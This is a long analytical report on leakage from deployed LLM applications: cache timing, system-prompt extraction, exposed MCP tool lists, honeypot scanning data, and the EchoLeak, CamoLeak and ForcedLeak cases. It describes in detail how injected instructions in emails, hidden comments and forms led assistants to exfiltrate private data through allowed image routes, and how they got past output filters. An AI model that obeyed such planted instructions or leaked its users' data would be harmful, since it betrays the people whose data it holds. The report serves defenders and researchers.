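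This channel therefore remains at least partly open in 2026 to anyone who can watch the packets, including the user and the user's employer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) considers it as a way for companies to find AI agents that employees run without approval. The company would need to record traffic at a point the agent's packets pass through and train a classifier for each agent and provider. Even then, it would get only a probable answer and would not learn which employee was responsible.

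### What prompt caching reveals

A provider can save computation by caching prompts, which means storing the model's intermediate calculations and reusing them when another prompt begins with the same text. The first token of the response then arrives sooner. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this difference in response time to find out which providers cached prompts and who shared the cache.

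To test whether a provider cached prompts, researchers sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account. From a second account, they sent a prompt that began with the first 4,750 of those letters and measured how long the first token took to arrive. They also timed prompts made of entirely new letters, which could not be in any cache. They collected 250 timings for each of the two kinds of prompt and concluded that the provider used caching only if chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in 100 million tests. Each test cost at most about $8.

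Tests in September and October 2024 detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. At seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, at least one model had a cache that all customers shared. Response delay was often easy to measure because more than half of the APIs reported the server's processing time, often in an undocumented header.

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small responded faster when only the beginning of a prompt matched an earlier one. Computation from the earlier prompt can be reused this way only if the model processes each token without using the tokens that follow, as chat models do. Many embedding models also use later tokens, so the response times revealed a design detail that OpenAI had not disclosed.

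A shared cache could in principle also reveal an application's system prompt, because every request from the application begins with it. An outsider could send a guess to the same provider and see whether the reply came unusually fast. A long stretch of the guess would have to match word for word, because detection was no better than chance for short matches. The method is therefore better suited to confirming a leaked prompt than to discovering one. Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts one token at a time and could not reliably detect a single extra matching token. Each attempt also put their own guess in the cache, which spoiled any repeat measurement.

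At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, such as no longer sharing the cache between organisations. Delaying the fast replies would hide the cache entirely, but customers would lose the extra speed. *Mirage* proposes a new way to isolate cached data.

Separate caches for each organisation protect the camping shop from other API customers, but the shop's visitors still share one cache because all their messages reach the provider through the shop's account. A visitor could therefore, in principle, test whether someone else had recently opened a conversation with the same long message, provided the shop's own server didn't add too much random delay.

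## Extracting the system prompt and the list of tools

Outsiders rarely need a cache to recover a system prompt, because the model receives the whole prompt with every message and will often repeat it. Operators write the prompt to explain the application to the model, so anyone who reads it can learn about the application too.

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stock-control assistant for a warehouse. The assistant's prompt names three functions, which look up a product's quantity, order more of it and predict demand. It lists each function's arguments, such as a product code and a month. It also contains a business rule that if fewer than ten units are left, the assistant predicts demand and reorders if demand is high. A competitor could copy much of the service from this text. An attacker would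 learn that the assistant can place orders, and the stock level below which it may do so.

The model also needs a description of each tool. In the test agent of *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026), these descriptions are part of the system prompt. An invented description for the camping shop's order lookup shows how much a few lines can disclose:

| Part | Invented example | What an outsider learns |
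|---|---|---|
| Name | `campbase_find_order` | The shop has an internal system called Campbase |
| Purpose | Returns the address and delivery date of any order | The tool is not limited to the customer's own orders |
| Arguments | Order number (eight digits), email (optional) | The format of an order number, and that the lookup works without an email address |

The prompts of real agents can be much longer. *Just Ask* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, disclosed 6,973 tokens of its instructions after a plain request. Its subagents, which handle parts of a task, refused at first but disclosed theirs when the researchers had the main agent try other approaches. According to their prompts, one subagent could read files but not change them, and another had detailed rules about destructive commands.

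### Why a model can repeat its instructions

A harness can keep a password from a model by never sending it, but the harness has to send instructions because the model must read them to follow them. The instructions arrive in the same sequence of tokens as the user's message.

The model computes each token of its reply from the whole sequence of text it receives, including the system prompt. It can copy a passage from that prompt in the same way that it quotes a customer's question. An instruction to keep the prompt secret adds more text to the sequence, and the model may or may not give it priority over the user's request.

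### The first systematic measurement

By 2023, users had published what they claimed were the hidden prompts of Bing Chat and other products, but few people could check them. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) therefore tested 11 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, with prompts the researchers already knew. The test prompts were 500 machine-written instructions, 200 opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations and 153 descriptions of roles such as a food critic.

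Researchers wrote five requests for the prompt and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. They tried all 105 on each prompt for most models, but for GPT-4 they used only the 15 that had worked best in development. Recovering one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

The stricter of their two measures required every sentence of the prompt to appear word for word in the attacker's guess. A stray capital letter was enough to fail it, so they also used a looser one:

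$$\frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(p,g)|}{|p|}\ge 0.9$$

Here *p* is the true prompt, *g* is the guess, and LCS is the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The attack succeeds if this sequence covers at least 90% of the prompt. Extra text in the guess doesn't lower the score, so a guess can pass even if it includes invented sentences.

By the looser measure, the attack recovered between 67.9% of prompts from Alpaca-7B and 95.2% from Llama-2-chat-70B, averaged over the three sets. GPT-4 leaked 86.0% of its prompts by this measure and 63.3% word for word. Llama 2 and the GPT models mark the boundary between the system prompt and the user's text, but this didn't prevent the leaks.

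These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models are several generations old, most of the prompts were short, and none of the models had been told to keep its prompt secret. Later studies have tested longer prompts and models with more safety training.

A recovered prompt can also help identify the model. The hidden prompt is one of the main obstacles for tools like LLMmap. An attacker who has recovered it can give it to each candidate model and compare the answers with the target's. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 60 simulated services with six candidate models. They identified the right model 71.7% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

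### Agents with tools

Li and colleagues tested whether extraction still works on longer prompts and on agents that show little text. For the chatbot tests, they tested GPT-4o with 150 system prompts of about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens, including some leaked from commercial services. An older method recovered less as the prompts became longer and more structured. It also did worse when a script hid the model's reasoning and tool calls, leaving only the final answer.

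The ExtraHerO method starts with a template of what system prompts usually contain, such as a role, tools, steps and an output format. One language model compares the target's replies with the template and notes what is missing, and another writes the next request. The method extracts the prompt one part at a time.

Li and colleagues also argue that counting shared words is a bad way to judge the result. In one example, the true prompt tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise coming events. A guess that tells the agent to *refuse* to do this scores 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while a guess that describes the right task in different words scores only 27. They therefore extracted the important terms from each true prompt, including names, operations and restrictions, and measured the share that appeared in the guess.

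On the chatbot, ExtraHerO recovered 30.9% of these terms on average, compared with 20.0% for the best older method. The researchers then tested six agents that operate a phone, browser or computer by looking at the screen. They put their requests in visible text on a web page, and an agent could leak its prompt by typing it into the page.

| Agent | Platform | Key terms recovered by ExtraHerO | Best of five older methods |
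|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | Phone | 76.9% | 0% |
| AppAgent | Phone | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| BrowserUse | Web | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| SeeAct | Web | 4.0% | 0% |
| Agent-S | Computer | 34.6% | 8.7% |
| UFO | Computer | 17.1% | 3.3% |

The older methods recovered no key terms in 24 of their 30 tests. ExtraHerO did better, but for five of the six agents it missed at least about two thirds of the terms. It did worst on SeeAct, whose tool descriptions are unusually long.

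The measure may also overstate how well the method works, because it doesn't penalise inventions. For the warehouse assistant, ExtraHerO recovered every key term, but it also added duties that aren't in the real prompt, such as regulatory compliance and checking the reliability of suppliers. GPT-4o wrote many of the test prompts, which may have made them easier for a language model to guess.

### Telling a true prompt from an invented one

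A model asked for its instructions may make up convincing ones, and an outsider normally has no original to compare them with. The usual test is to extract the prompt several times in different ways and check whether the results agree, since invented instructions should vary between attempts.

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to apply this test. Its input was one extraction and others from the same target, and it estimated how much of the true prompt that one extraction contained. When its confidence was at least 90%, it was right more than 90% of the time for most of the models they report, and about 80% of the time for Alpaca-7B.

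Agreement between extractions can reveal a change in the prompt. An Anthropic employee had published the system prompt of Claude 3 as it stood on 4 March 2024. Nine days later, Zhang and colleagues extracted the prompt in several languages and translated the results back into English. All the translations lacked the same three sentences from the published prompt and had the same extra one. Random errors are unlikely to produce this pattern, so Anthropic had probably edited the prompt in between.

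The test is less convincing when it compares meanings instead of exact words. *Just Ask* used an agent that chose among 28 kinds of request, favouring those that had worked before or that it had seldom tried. The paper measured how similar in meaning the results were across repeated attempts with the same kind of request and across attempts with different kinds, then averaged the two scores. It counted an average of at least 0.7 as success, and all 41 models reached that threshold.

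That 100% success rate greatly overstates how much was extracted. Only 2% of the extractions (one model, Grok) contained the actual text of a prompt. Another 29% gave specific rules, and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Any assistant might describe itself this way, whatever its prompt contained. Some of the models may not have had a long hidden prompt, since the researchers used an API rather than finished products.

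A model can also be consistently wrong. LLMmap relies on this when it recognises Phi-3-mini by its claim to be GPT-4. Similarity scores can mislead too. In Li and colleagues' results on MobileAgent, one older method produced a guess that was 74% similar in meaning to the true prompt but contained none of its key terms. Their scale may differ from that of *Just Ask*, but a score of 0.7 doesn't guarantee that an attacker has learned anything specific.

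Comparing an extracted prompt with a known original is better evidence of accuracy than agreement between attempts. The *Just Ask* extraction of Grok's prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the version xAI had published. For two programming agents with public source code, the similarity was 0.87 (Gemini CLI) and 0.67 (Codex CLI). In further tests with known prompts, agreement between attempts had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy, but those tests always had a real prompt to find.

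An outsider who doesn't have the real prompt to compare against can still check individual claims. If the camping shop's assistant says it has an order lookup tool, the tent customer can ask when her parcel will arrive and see whether the answer is right.

### Instructions and filters against extraction

The simplest defence is to add a sentence forbidding disclosure to the system prompt. *Just Ask* tested this on four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The average similarity between the extracted and true prompts fell by only 6.0%, from 0.719 to 0.676, and for Claude it rose slightly. A longer warning that described known extraction methods reduced average similarity by 18.4%.

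Li and colleagues found a larger effect, probably because they also counted key terms. With an instruction against disclosure, the share of terms that ExtraHerO recovered fell from 49.9% to 14.6%, while similarity in meaning fell only from 81.4% to 72.6%. Such an instruction may hide many details, including tool names, even when the prompt's general purpose still leaks. Li and colleagues did not design their method to get around a defence, so a determined attacker might do better.

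An operator can also filter the model's replies. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that blocked any reply containing five consecutive words or word pieces from the prompt. It stopped their original attack completely on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They then asked other models to disguise the text in a way that the attacker could reverse. Alpaca-7B couldn't do this reliably, and the filter blocked nearly everything. Llama-2-chat-70B, which was better at following instructions, still leaked between 68% and 80% of its prompts.

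### Tool lists and workflows that anyone can read

Some systems disclose their tools without any extraction. The Model Context Protocol requires a server that offers tools to answer a listing request with the tools available to that client. Each entry contains a name, a description in ordinary language and the format of the arguments. The list is much more reliable than an extracted prompt because it comes directly from the server's software, not from a model's recollection or paraphrase. However, it doesn't contain the instructions of the applications that use the server.

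This disclosure is intentional, since a client can't use a tool it doesn't know about. A server may show different tools to clients with different permissions, but only if it checks who is asking. The first version of the protocol, released in November 2024, did not require remote servers to check. In March 2025 the protocol adopted OAuth, a common standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) notes that OAuth is still optional and that many servers have no authentication.

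*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet. Of these, 3,233 (40.6%) showed their tools to anyone, 29.0% required a fixed key or token, and 30.5% used OAuth. Most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses and phone numbers.

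Padilla found that 91.8% of the 414 servers he tested in July 2026 lacked OAuth. That looks much worse, but a server without OAuth may still require a key. The equivalent figure in Zhou and colleagues' study is about 70%. Such counts also go out of date quickly, as 41.6% of the servers Padilla confirmed in one scan had disappeared three days later.

Platforms for building agents can expose even more. Intruder, a company that sells security scans, searched public records of website certificates for AI software that people run on their own servers. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, gives the company's counts:

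| Software | Use | Instances on the internet | Open without authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowise | Building agents | Over 2,650 | 92 (about 3%) |
| Langflow | Building agents | Over 300 | 25 (about 8%) |
| Open WebUI | Chat interface | Over 12,000 | 24 (about 0.2%) |
| Ollama | Running models | Over 5,200 | 1,652 (about 31%) |

The 92 Flowise instances exposed their workflows, prompts and connections to other services. In an article for The Hacker News in May 2026, Intruder described one that displayed the entire business logic of a chatbot service. A visitor could see the list of stored credentials but not their values. An attacker could still run the tools that used those credentials and change the workflow. Many of the projects that Intruder examined leave authentication off by default.

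Intruder also sent a one-word greeting to each Ollama server that listed a model. Some replies revealed what the operator used the model for. One reply described the model as an assistant connected to the operator's cloud management systems, although Intruder had not asked about its instructions.

Ordinary software bugs can also expose the system prompt. According to OSV's security advisory *PYSEC 2026 2741* (2026), one version of Open WebUI sent the administrator's system prompt to every logged-in user as part of the list of available models. Instructing the model not to reveal the prompt would not have prevented this leak, because the model was not involved in it.

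### Whether the prompt should be secret

Li and colleagues treat the system prompt as valuable intellectual property that operators need to protect. Some websites sell prompts, and the prompt may be most of what a company owns if it built its product on someone else's model. *Just Ask* adds a security reason to protect it: a prompt can reveal when the model refuses and which exceptions it allows, so an attacker can write a request that fits an exception.

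Li and colleagues tried to measure this advantage with prompt injections that made the chatbot print a set phrase. The injections worked 13.3% of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.7% of the time with one from ExtraHerO. But the two versions also differed in wording, and only one included a command to ignore earlier instructions. Prompts from an older method, which had recovered just 0.3% of the key terms, raised the success rate to 40.7%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the wording or from adding any plausible prompt. A fairer test would keep the wording the same and insert the prompt of an unrelated service.

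OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, takes a different position in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. It advises operators not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. An attacker can work out many of the prompt's rules by using the application and seeing what it refuses. On this view, a leak does serious harm only if the prompt contained something that shouldn't have been there, or if the application relied on the model to enforce a rule.

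The two positions are compatible. A company may reasonably want to make its prompt harder to copy, and hiding the details may slow an attacker down. But every defence these researchers tested let the prompt leak at least some of the time, so the operator has to plan for an attacker who knows the whole prompt.

OWASP therefore recommends keeping passwords, API keys and database names out of the prompt. The camping shop's harness can hold the key to the order database and add it to each lookup after the model has written the tool call, so the model never receives the key and can't repeat it.

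The Flowise case shows that hiding the key is not enough if anyone can use the tool that uses it. Suppose the shop's prompt tells the assistant to discuss an order only with the customer who placed it, but the lookup accepts any eight-digit number. A stranger could persuade the model to look up someone else's order without seeing the key. To prevent this, the shop's server should identify the customer from her login and return only her orders, whatever number the model supplies.

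The same applies to spending limits and permissions. OWASP gives the example of a bank whose chatbot prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. The bank could publish that limit on its website if the payment system enforces it, but if only the prompt does, a successful injection could remove it. When an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends separate agents, each with only the permissions its task requires. An MCP server should check permissions both when a client requests the list of tools and when it calls one, since the client may already know the name of a tool that the list leaves out.

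## EchoLeak: what the display of output reveals and permits

An application that gives the model only data the current user may see can still leak that data when it displays the answer. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could steal confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, by emailing an employee. They named the vulnerability EchoLeak.

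### How displaying an answer sends a request

Models usually format their output in Markdown, a simple notation that also covers links and images. *A New Era in LLM Security* (2024) describes how GPT-4 writes a picture's web address in Markdown and OpenAI's interface then displays the picture.

The browser requests an image from another server as soon as the answer appears, but follows an ordinary link only when the user clicks it.

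Either kind of request gives the other server the time of the request, the user's network address and the full web address requested, which can contain extra text after the server's name. Suppose the camping shop's assistant has just looked up an order, and an instruction planted in a customer review makes it add an image whose address includes the buyer's postcode. The buyer's browser then sends the postcode to whoever owns the image server, while she sees at most a small picture or a broken-image icon.

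An outsider can learn how an application displays text by asking it for a bold word, a link or an image from a server they own. A website may also send the browser a content security policy, a set of rules that include which servers the page may load images from. Any visitor can read the policy with the browser's developer tools, and it often reveals which other services the operator uses.

### How EchoLeak worked

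Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's emails, files and chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send them an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the discoverers' account of an email containing a prompt injection that got past four of Microsoft's controls:

| Control | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
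| Prompt-injection classifier | Block emails that contain instructions for the model | The email seemed to address its human recipient |
| Link removal | Remove outside links and images from answers | It overlooked some less common ways of writing them in Markdown |
| Content security policy | Stop the browser from loading images from outside servers | It allowed Microsoft services that would themselves fetch an outside address |
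| Source references | Show which documents Copilot had used | The email asked its reader not to mention it |

The attack started when an employee asked Copilot a question and the search returned the email along with internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions and put the most sensitive information it had received into the address of an image. The employee's browser requested the image from a Microsoft Teams service, which the policy allowed, and that service passed the request to the attacker's server. The researchers had first found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

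Ravia calls this a "scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The model could leak anything in its input, including the earlier conversation and any files Copilot had retrieved.

The email also had to appear in the search results. The researchers made it long and had it cover many workplace subjects, such as leave and the training of new employees, so that many different questions would each match some part of it. They report that this worked for various topics but give no success rate. "Zero-click" means that the employee did not have to open the email or click a link, but she still had to ask Copilot a question that retrieved it.

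The researchers had to study how the system displayed output before they could use it to get data out. They tested which forms of link survived the filter, then examined the servers allowed by the content security policy. The list that Ravia reproduces has 29 different entries, 11 of which cover every subdomain of a domain, including one for Teams.

In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short comment on Ravia's article, Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already found in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, overstate its novelty when they call it the first known case in which someone used prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in commercial use. One of the earlier cases was also in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher reported in February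 2024 that an email could make Copilot put inbox data into a link, and Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. Unlike EchoLeak, that attack required the victim to click the link.

### Severity and repair

Security organisations rate vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of EchoLeak, lists two ratings, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

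Microsoft and NVD both assumed an easy attack over the internet that needs no account and no action by the victim, and both rated the loss of confidentiality as high. But Microsoft also judged that the harm extended beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could alter some data. In the CVSS formula, the wider harm alone would raise NVD's 7.5 to 8.6, and the altered data adds 0.7 to reach Microsoft's 9.3.

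The score also depends on whether the victim has to do something. In June 2026, Microsoft disclosed another leak in the same product, in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), and rated it 6.5. Its individual ratings match NVD's for EchoLeak except that it requires user action, which lowers the score by one point. Microsoft does not explain how the later attack worked, and the attack may not have involved the display of output.

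Aim Security reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Both companies disclosed it on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and customers did not need to act.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, and the public advisory does not describe the fix. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Copilot now removes embedded images and the overlooked form of link from incoming outside content, and that organisations can restrict its use of outside messages. They worked only from public information and did not test either change.

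The discoverers' accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* mentions a setting that makes Copilot ignore outside emails. Both can be true if Microsoft added the setting as part of the fix, but neither gives a date for the setting.

### The same leak in GitHub and Salesforce

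GitHub Copilot Chat answers programmers' questions about code stored on GitHub. In June 2025, a researcher at the security company Legit Security found that it followed instructions in a pull request (a proposed change to a project), even those in a comment that GitHub hides from readers. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how the assistant followed the hidden instructions when another programmer asked about the pull request, using that programmer's permissions, which included access to private code.

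GitHub's content security policy was much stricter than Microsoft's and allowed images only from GitHub's own domains. GitHub displays outside images through a proxy, a server that fetches an image and passes it on. Every address on the proxy carries a cryptographic signature that only GitHub can create, so the model could not write a valid new address containing stolen text.

The researcher got around this by obtaining valid addresses in advance, one for each character. The assistant then displayed the corresponding images in order, and the sequence of requests spelled out the private text. In a demonstration, this revealed the description of an unpatched vulnerability in a private project. Legit Security gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.6. By August 2025, GitHub had fixed it by turning off all images in Copilot Chat.

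Salesforce's Agentforce is a system of AI agents for sales and customer service. In a case called ForcedLeak, an attacker typed instructions into a public form that companies use to collect enquiries from potential customers. When an employee later asked the agent about that enquiry, the agent looked up other people's email addresses and put them into the URL of an image.

Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked that image, but as Willison explains, it still allowed a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers, from the security company Noma, bought the domain and received the data there. Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce's products, quotes Noma as saying the theft "would have been impossible" without this step.

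Noma reported the flaw in July 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce recovered the domain and, from 8 September, made Agentforce check addresses against a trusted list. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Salesforce as saying that this stops agents from calling or generating malicious links.

| | EchoLeak | CamoLeak | ForcedLeak |
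|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | GitHub Copilot Chat | Salesforce Agentforce |
| Source of the instructions | An email | A hidden comment | A public enquiry form |
| Private data within reach | Emails, files and chats | Private code and issues | Records of potential customers |
| Permitted route out | A Teams service | GitHub's image proxy | An expired domain |
| Known repair | Changes on Microsoft's servers | No images in chat | Corrected policy and a second list of trusted addresses |

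Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. All three products had this combination, and each could send data out through an image that the browser loaded automatically. All three also had a content security policy that blocked images from unknown servers, but in each case the researchers sent the data through a destination that the policy allowed.

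### What each defence leaves open

GitHub chose the most direct defence, which is to load no outside images. This stops the automatic request, and users lose only pictures. But clickable links still work, and other features may load images too. *Takedown* (2025), a study of attacks on coding agents, found that one agent's built-in diagram tool accepted diagrams containing outside images, which the agent fetched without asking the user. An operator who blocks images therefore has to check every feature that can load one.

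Operators who want to keep images can limit them to a list of permitted destinations. One way is to filter the model's answer before displaying it, but the filter must recognise every way of writing a link, and Microsoft's did not. *A New Era in LLM Security* proposes a filter that blocks addresses containing private data, but it could miss data the model has encoded, for example by writing each letter as a number.

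A content security policy is harder to evade this way because the browser applies it to the request itself, regardless of how the model wrote the address. However, rules about images do not stop a user from following a link, and an app that displays answers without a browser may not apply the policy.

Both methods are only as good as the list. Each entry is a promise about everything on that domain, and in the Teams and Salesforce cases the promise was false. Reddy and Gujral recommend naming exact servers instead of whole domains. They also suggest that any proxy should refuse certain kinds of address. CamoLeak succeeded although every address was genuine, because the choice of address carried the information. With *n* permitted addresses, a series of *k* requests can take

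$$n^k$$

different forms. Fifty addresses and four requests are enough for 6.25 million messages. If an attacker can see which permitted images a browser requests, a list of exact addresses will slow the leak down but not stop it.

Displaying plain text removes both images and clickable links. Amazon fixed a similar leak in Amazon Q for Business, an assistant for companies, by no longer displaying links. Users can still copy an address from plain text into a browser, and some programs automatically turn anything that looks like a web address into a link. Plain text also makes long answers harder to read, and a shopping assistant that can't link to a product is much less useful.

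The application can instead ask for confirmation before it opens a link or contacts another server. Reddy and Gujral rate human approval highly in a table of defences, although their ratings are theoretical. Approval works only if the user can recognise a suspicious address, and *Trust No AI* notes that an attacker can hide data in a link as invisible characters. In EchoLeak, the address began with the name of a real Microsoft service, so many employees would probably have approved it, and a warning that showed only the server's name would not have helped.

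None of these measures applies if the request never goes through the user's display. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that researchers reported in June 2025. An email with hidden instructions made the agent find private data in the user's inbox and visit a web address containing it. OpenAI's servers made that visit, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded it. To prevent this, the operator has to restrict which addresses the agent's tools can contact.

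### Testing how an application displays text

A defender can test how an application displays output by using content that would be harmless even if every protection failed. They use a test account with no real data and a server whose logs they can read. Each test has its own fixed address, so the defender can tell from the logs which test caused a request.

| Test content | What to record |
|---|---|
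| A heading, a bold word and a list | Whether the interface converts formatting marks |
| A link to the tester's page | Whether it is clickable, whether the user sees the full address, and whether a request arrives before anyone clicks |
| An image on the tester's server | Whether it appears, and whether the request comes from the browser or from the operator's server |
| A diagram or web-page fragment containing an image | Whether it loads an image that the application otherwise blocks |

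A request that arrives before anyone clicks may come from a feature that generates link previews. The tester should try links and images in every form that the interface's version of Markdown accepts, since EchoLeak depended on a form that Microsoft had overlooked. It also makes sense to repeat the tests everywhere the answer can appear, because the same reply may be plain text in a phone app and a formatted page in a browser.

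If no image appears, the model may have declined to write the address, or the interface may have blocked it. The camping shop's developers can tell which by feeding the test text straight into the chat window's display code. An outsider can only ask the assistant, so they learn less from a negative result. A different model or a better-worded request might still produce the image.

The developers should also check who owns each domain on the list of permitted destinations, when its registration expires, and whether any service on it fetches URLs supplied by strangers. The first two checks would have revealed Salesforce's expired domain. The last takes more work, because a large company may run hundreds of services under one domain.

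No published study appears to have run the same display tests on many products. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) describes a repeatable test of a related problem. Planted instructions tell an agent to include an image and a link in its report, and the test gives half marks if these appear without the user's details filled in. In one example, the agent gave them their own section. The test measures what the agent writes, so it doesn't show whether an interface would load the image.

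The other evidence is individual discoveries, such as those in *Trust No AI* and in the dozen products that Willison mentions. These show that the problem has recurred in products from large companies, but they can't show how common it is, because researchers usually report the products they managed to attack and seldom those that passed the same tests.

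## Honeypot records of scanning for AI servers, 2025–2026

Honeypots, which are decoy systems that record whoever contacts them, give some evidence of what people other than researchers try to learn about deployed models. A honeypot has no real users, so nobody has an ordinary reason to send it a message. In 2025 and 2026, several security companies set up honeypots that looked like open model servers, which anyone on the internet can query without a password.

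### Eighty thousand sessions from two addresses

GreyNoise, a company that sells data about internet scanning, ran decoys that imitated Ollama servers. The decoys recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses accounted for 80,469 of these sessions (88%) over eleven days starting on 28 December.

The two addresses tried more than 73 model endpoints (the names and addresses that programs use to request particular models), covering every major vendor, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sent requests in both OpenAI's format and Google's. They asked Ollama servers for Claude and GPT-4o, although Ollama mostly runs open models. GreyNoise thinks the operator was looking for misconfigured proxies. Such a proxy passes requests on to a commercial vendor and pays with its owner's API key, so a stranger who finds an open one can use the vendor's models for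 free.

The messages were short and harmless:

| Message | Times recorded |
|---|---|
| A one-word greeting | 32,716 |
| How many states there are in the United States | 27,778 |
| The same question, plus today's date and which model is answering | 17,979 |
| Nothing (an empty message) | 8,073 |
| How many times the letter r appears in "strawberry" | 2,024 |

These add up to 88,570, more than the number of sessions from the two addresses. Some sessions probably contained several messages, or other scanners sent some of the messages.

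Almost every model gives the same answer about the number of states, so LLMmap could not use the question to tell models apart. It probably suits a scanner well, though, because a program can check the reply for the number 50 to distinguish a working model from an error page or a crude decoy. The question about "strawberry" may help separate weak models from strong ones, since many older models miscounted the letters.

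Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, also reported on 18 January seeing the question about the states in many requests to a honeypot, always in the same words. Stevens is a senior handler, or duty analyst, at the Internet Storm Center, run by the training organisation SANS. He gave no count, but his note independently supports GreyNoise's account. He thought the senders were looking for open models, "Not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them."

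GreyNoise drew the more alarming conclusion that a professional attacker was building a list of targets, because its sensors had previously recorded both addresses trying to exploit known software flaws, more than 200 in all. That history is good evidence that someone hostile had used the addresses, but it doesn't show what the list was for.

The same decoys recorded a separate campaign of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending a request to an address the attacker chooses. One version misused Ollama's function for downloading models. The campaign ran from October to January, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas, and came from 62 addresses in 27 countries. These requests tested for a software flaw and did not try to identify a model, so they don't count as model fingerprinting.

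### How seldom scanners ask a model for its name

Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for AI agents, ran decoys of four programs from 22 February to 3 June 2026. They were Ollama, the LiteLLM gateway, the agent OpenClaw, and LangServe, which puts applications built with LangChain on the web. Zenity Labs sorted most of the traffic by purpose:

| Purpose | Requests | Addresses |
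|---|---|---|
| Check that the server works, with a greeting or a request for its software version | About 60,000 | 235 |
| Read the server's list of models | About 31,000 | About 1,000 |
| Ask the model to identify itself | 446 | 57 |

Identity questions made up 0.5% of these requests. They came in more than four languages, and some asked for the exact version or the developer's name. Of the more than 1,400 addresses that took part in the scanning, about 4% asked a model to identify itself and roughly 70% read a list of models. Other visitors tested what the model could do, for example by asking it to do a calculation, list files or reveal its system prompt. Zenity Labs doesn't give a separate count for these tests.

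A few operators had a large effect on the totals. One address sent a greeting to each of eight models 2,619 times, or 20,952 requests in total. Another sent about 23,000 greetings to 31 models. If Zenity Labs counted all of these as checks that the server worked, two addresses produced nearly three quarters of that category. The number of addresses is therefore a better measure of how common each activity was than the number of requests, although one operator can use many addresses.

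The share of identity questions also varies between studies, so 0.5% can't be assumed to be the normal rate. In GreyNoise's table, 17,979 messages, about a fifth of the total, asked which model was answering, but most of them probably came from the same two addresses. More consistently, scanners who wanted a model's name asked for it. Neither company describes probes designed to identify a model from the way it answers. One reason is that an open server usually lists its models on request, which makes such probes unnecessary.

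A greeting can also test whether a server offers a particular model, because the request formats these servers use have the sender name the model that should answer. A sensible reply shows that the server offers a working model under that name. The server could still be running a different model, as some of the resellers in Zhang and colleagues' study apparently did, but this may not matter to the person scanning until they have found a server worth using.

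Researchers who test fingerprinting in the laboratory try to identify the model behind one target, whereas scanner operators search thousands of possible targets for any that will answer for free. Suppose a scanner has 100,000 addresses to check and 2,000 of them have a working model. Sending LLMmap's eight probes to every address would take 800,000 messages. Greeting each address first and probing only those that reply would take 116,000, and the scanner can skip the probes if the server lists its models.

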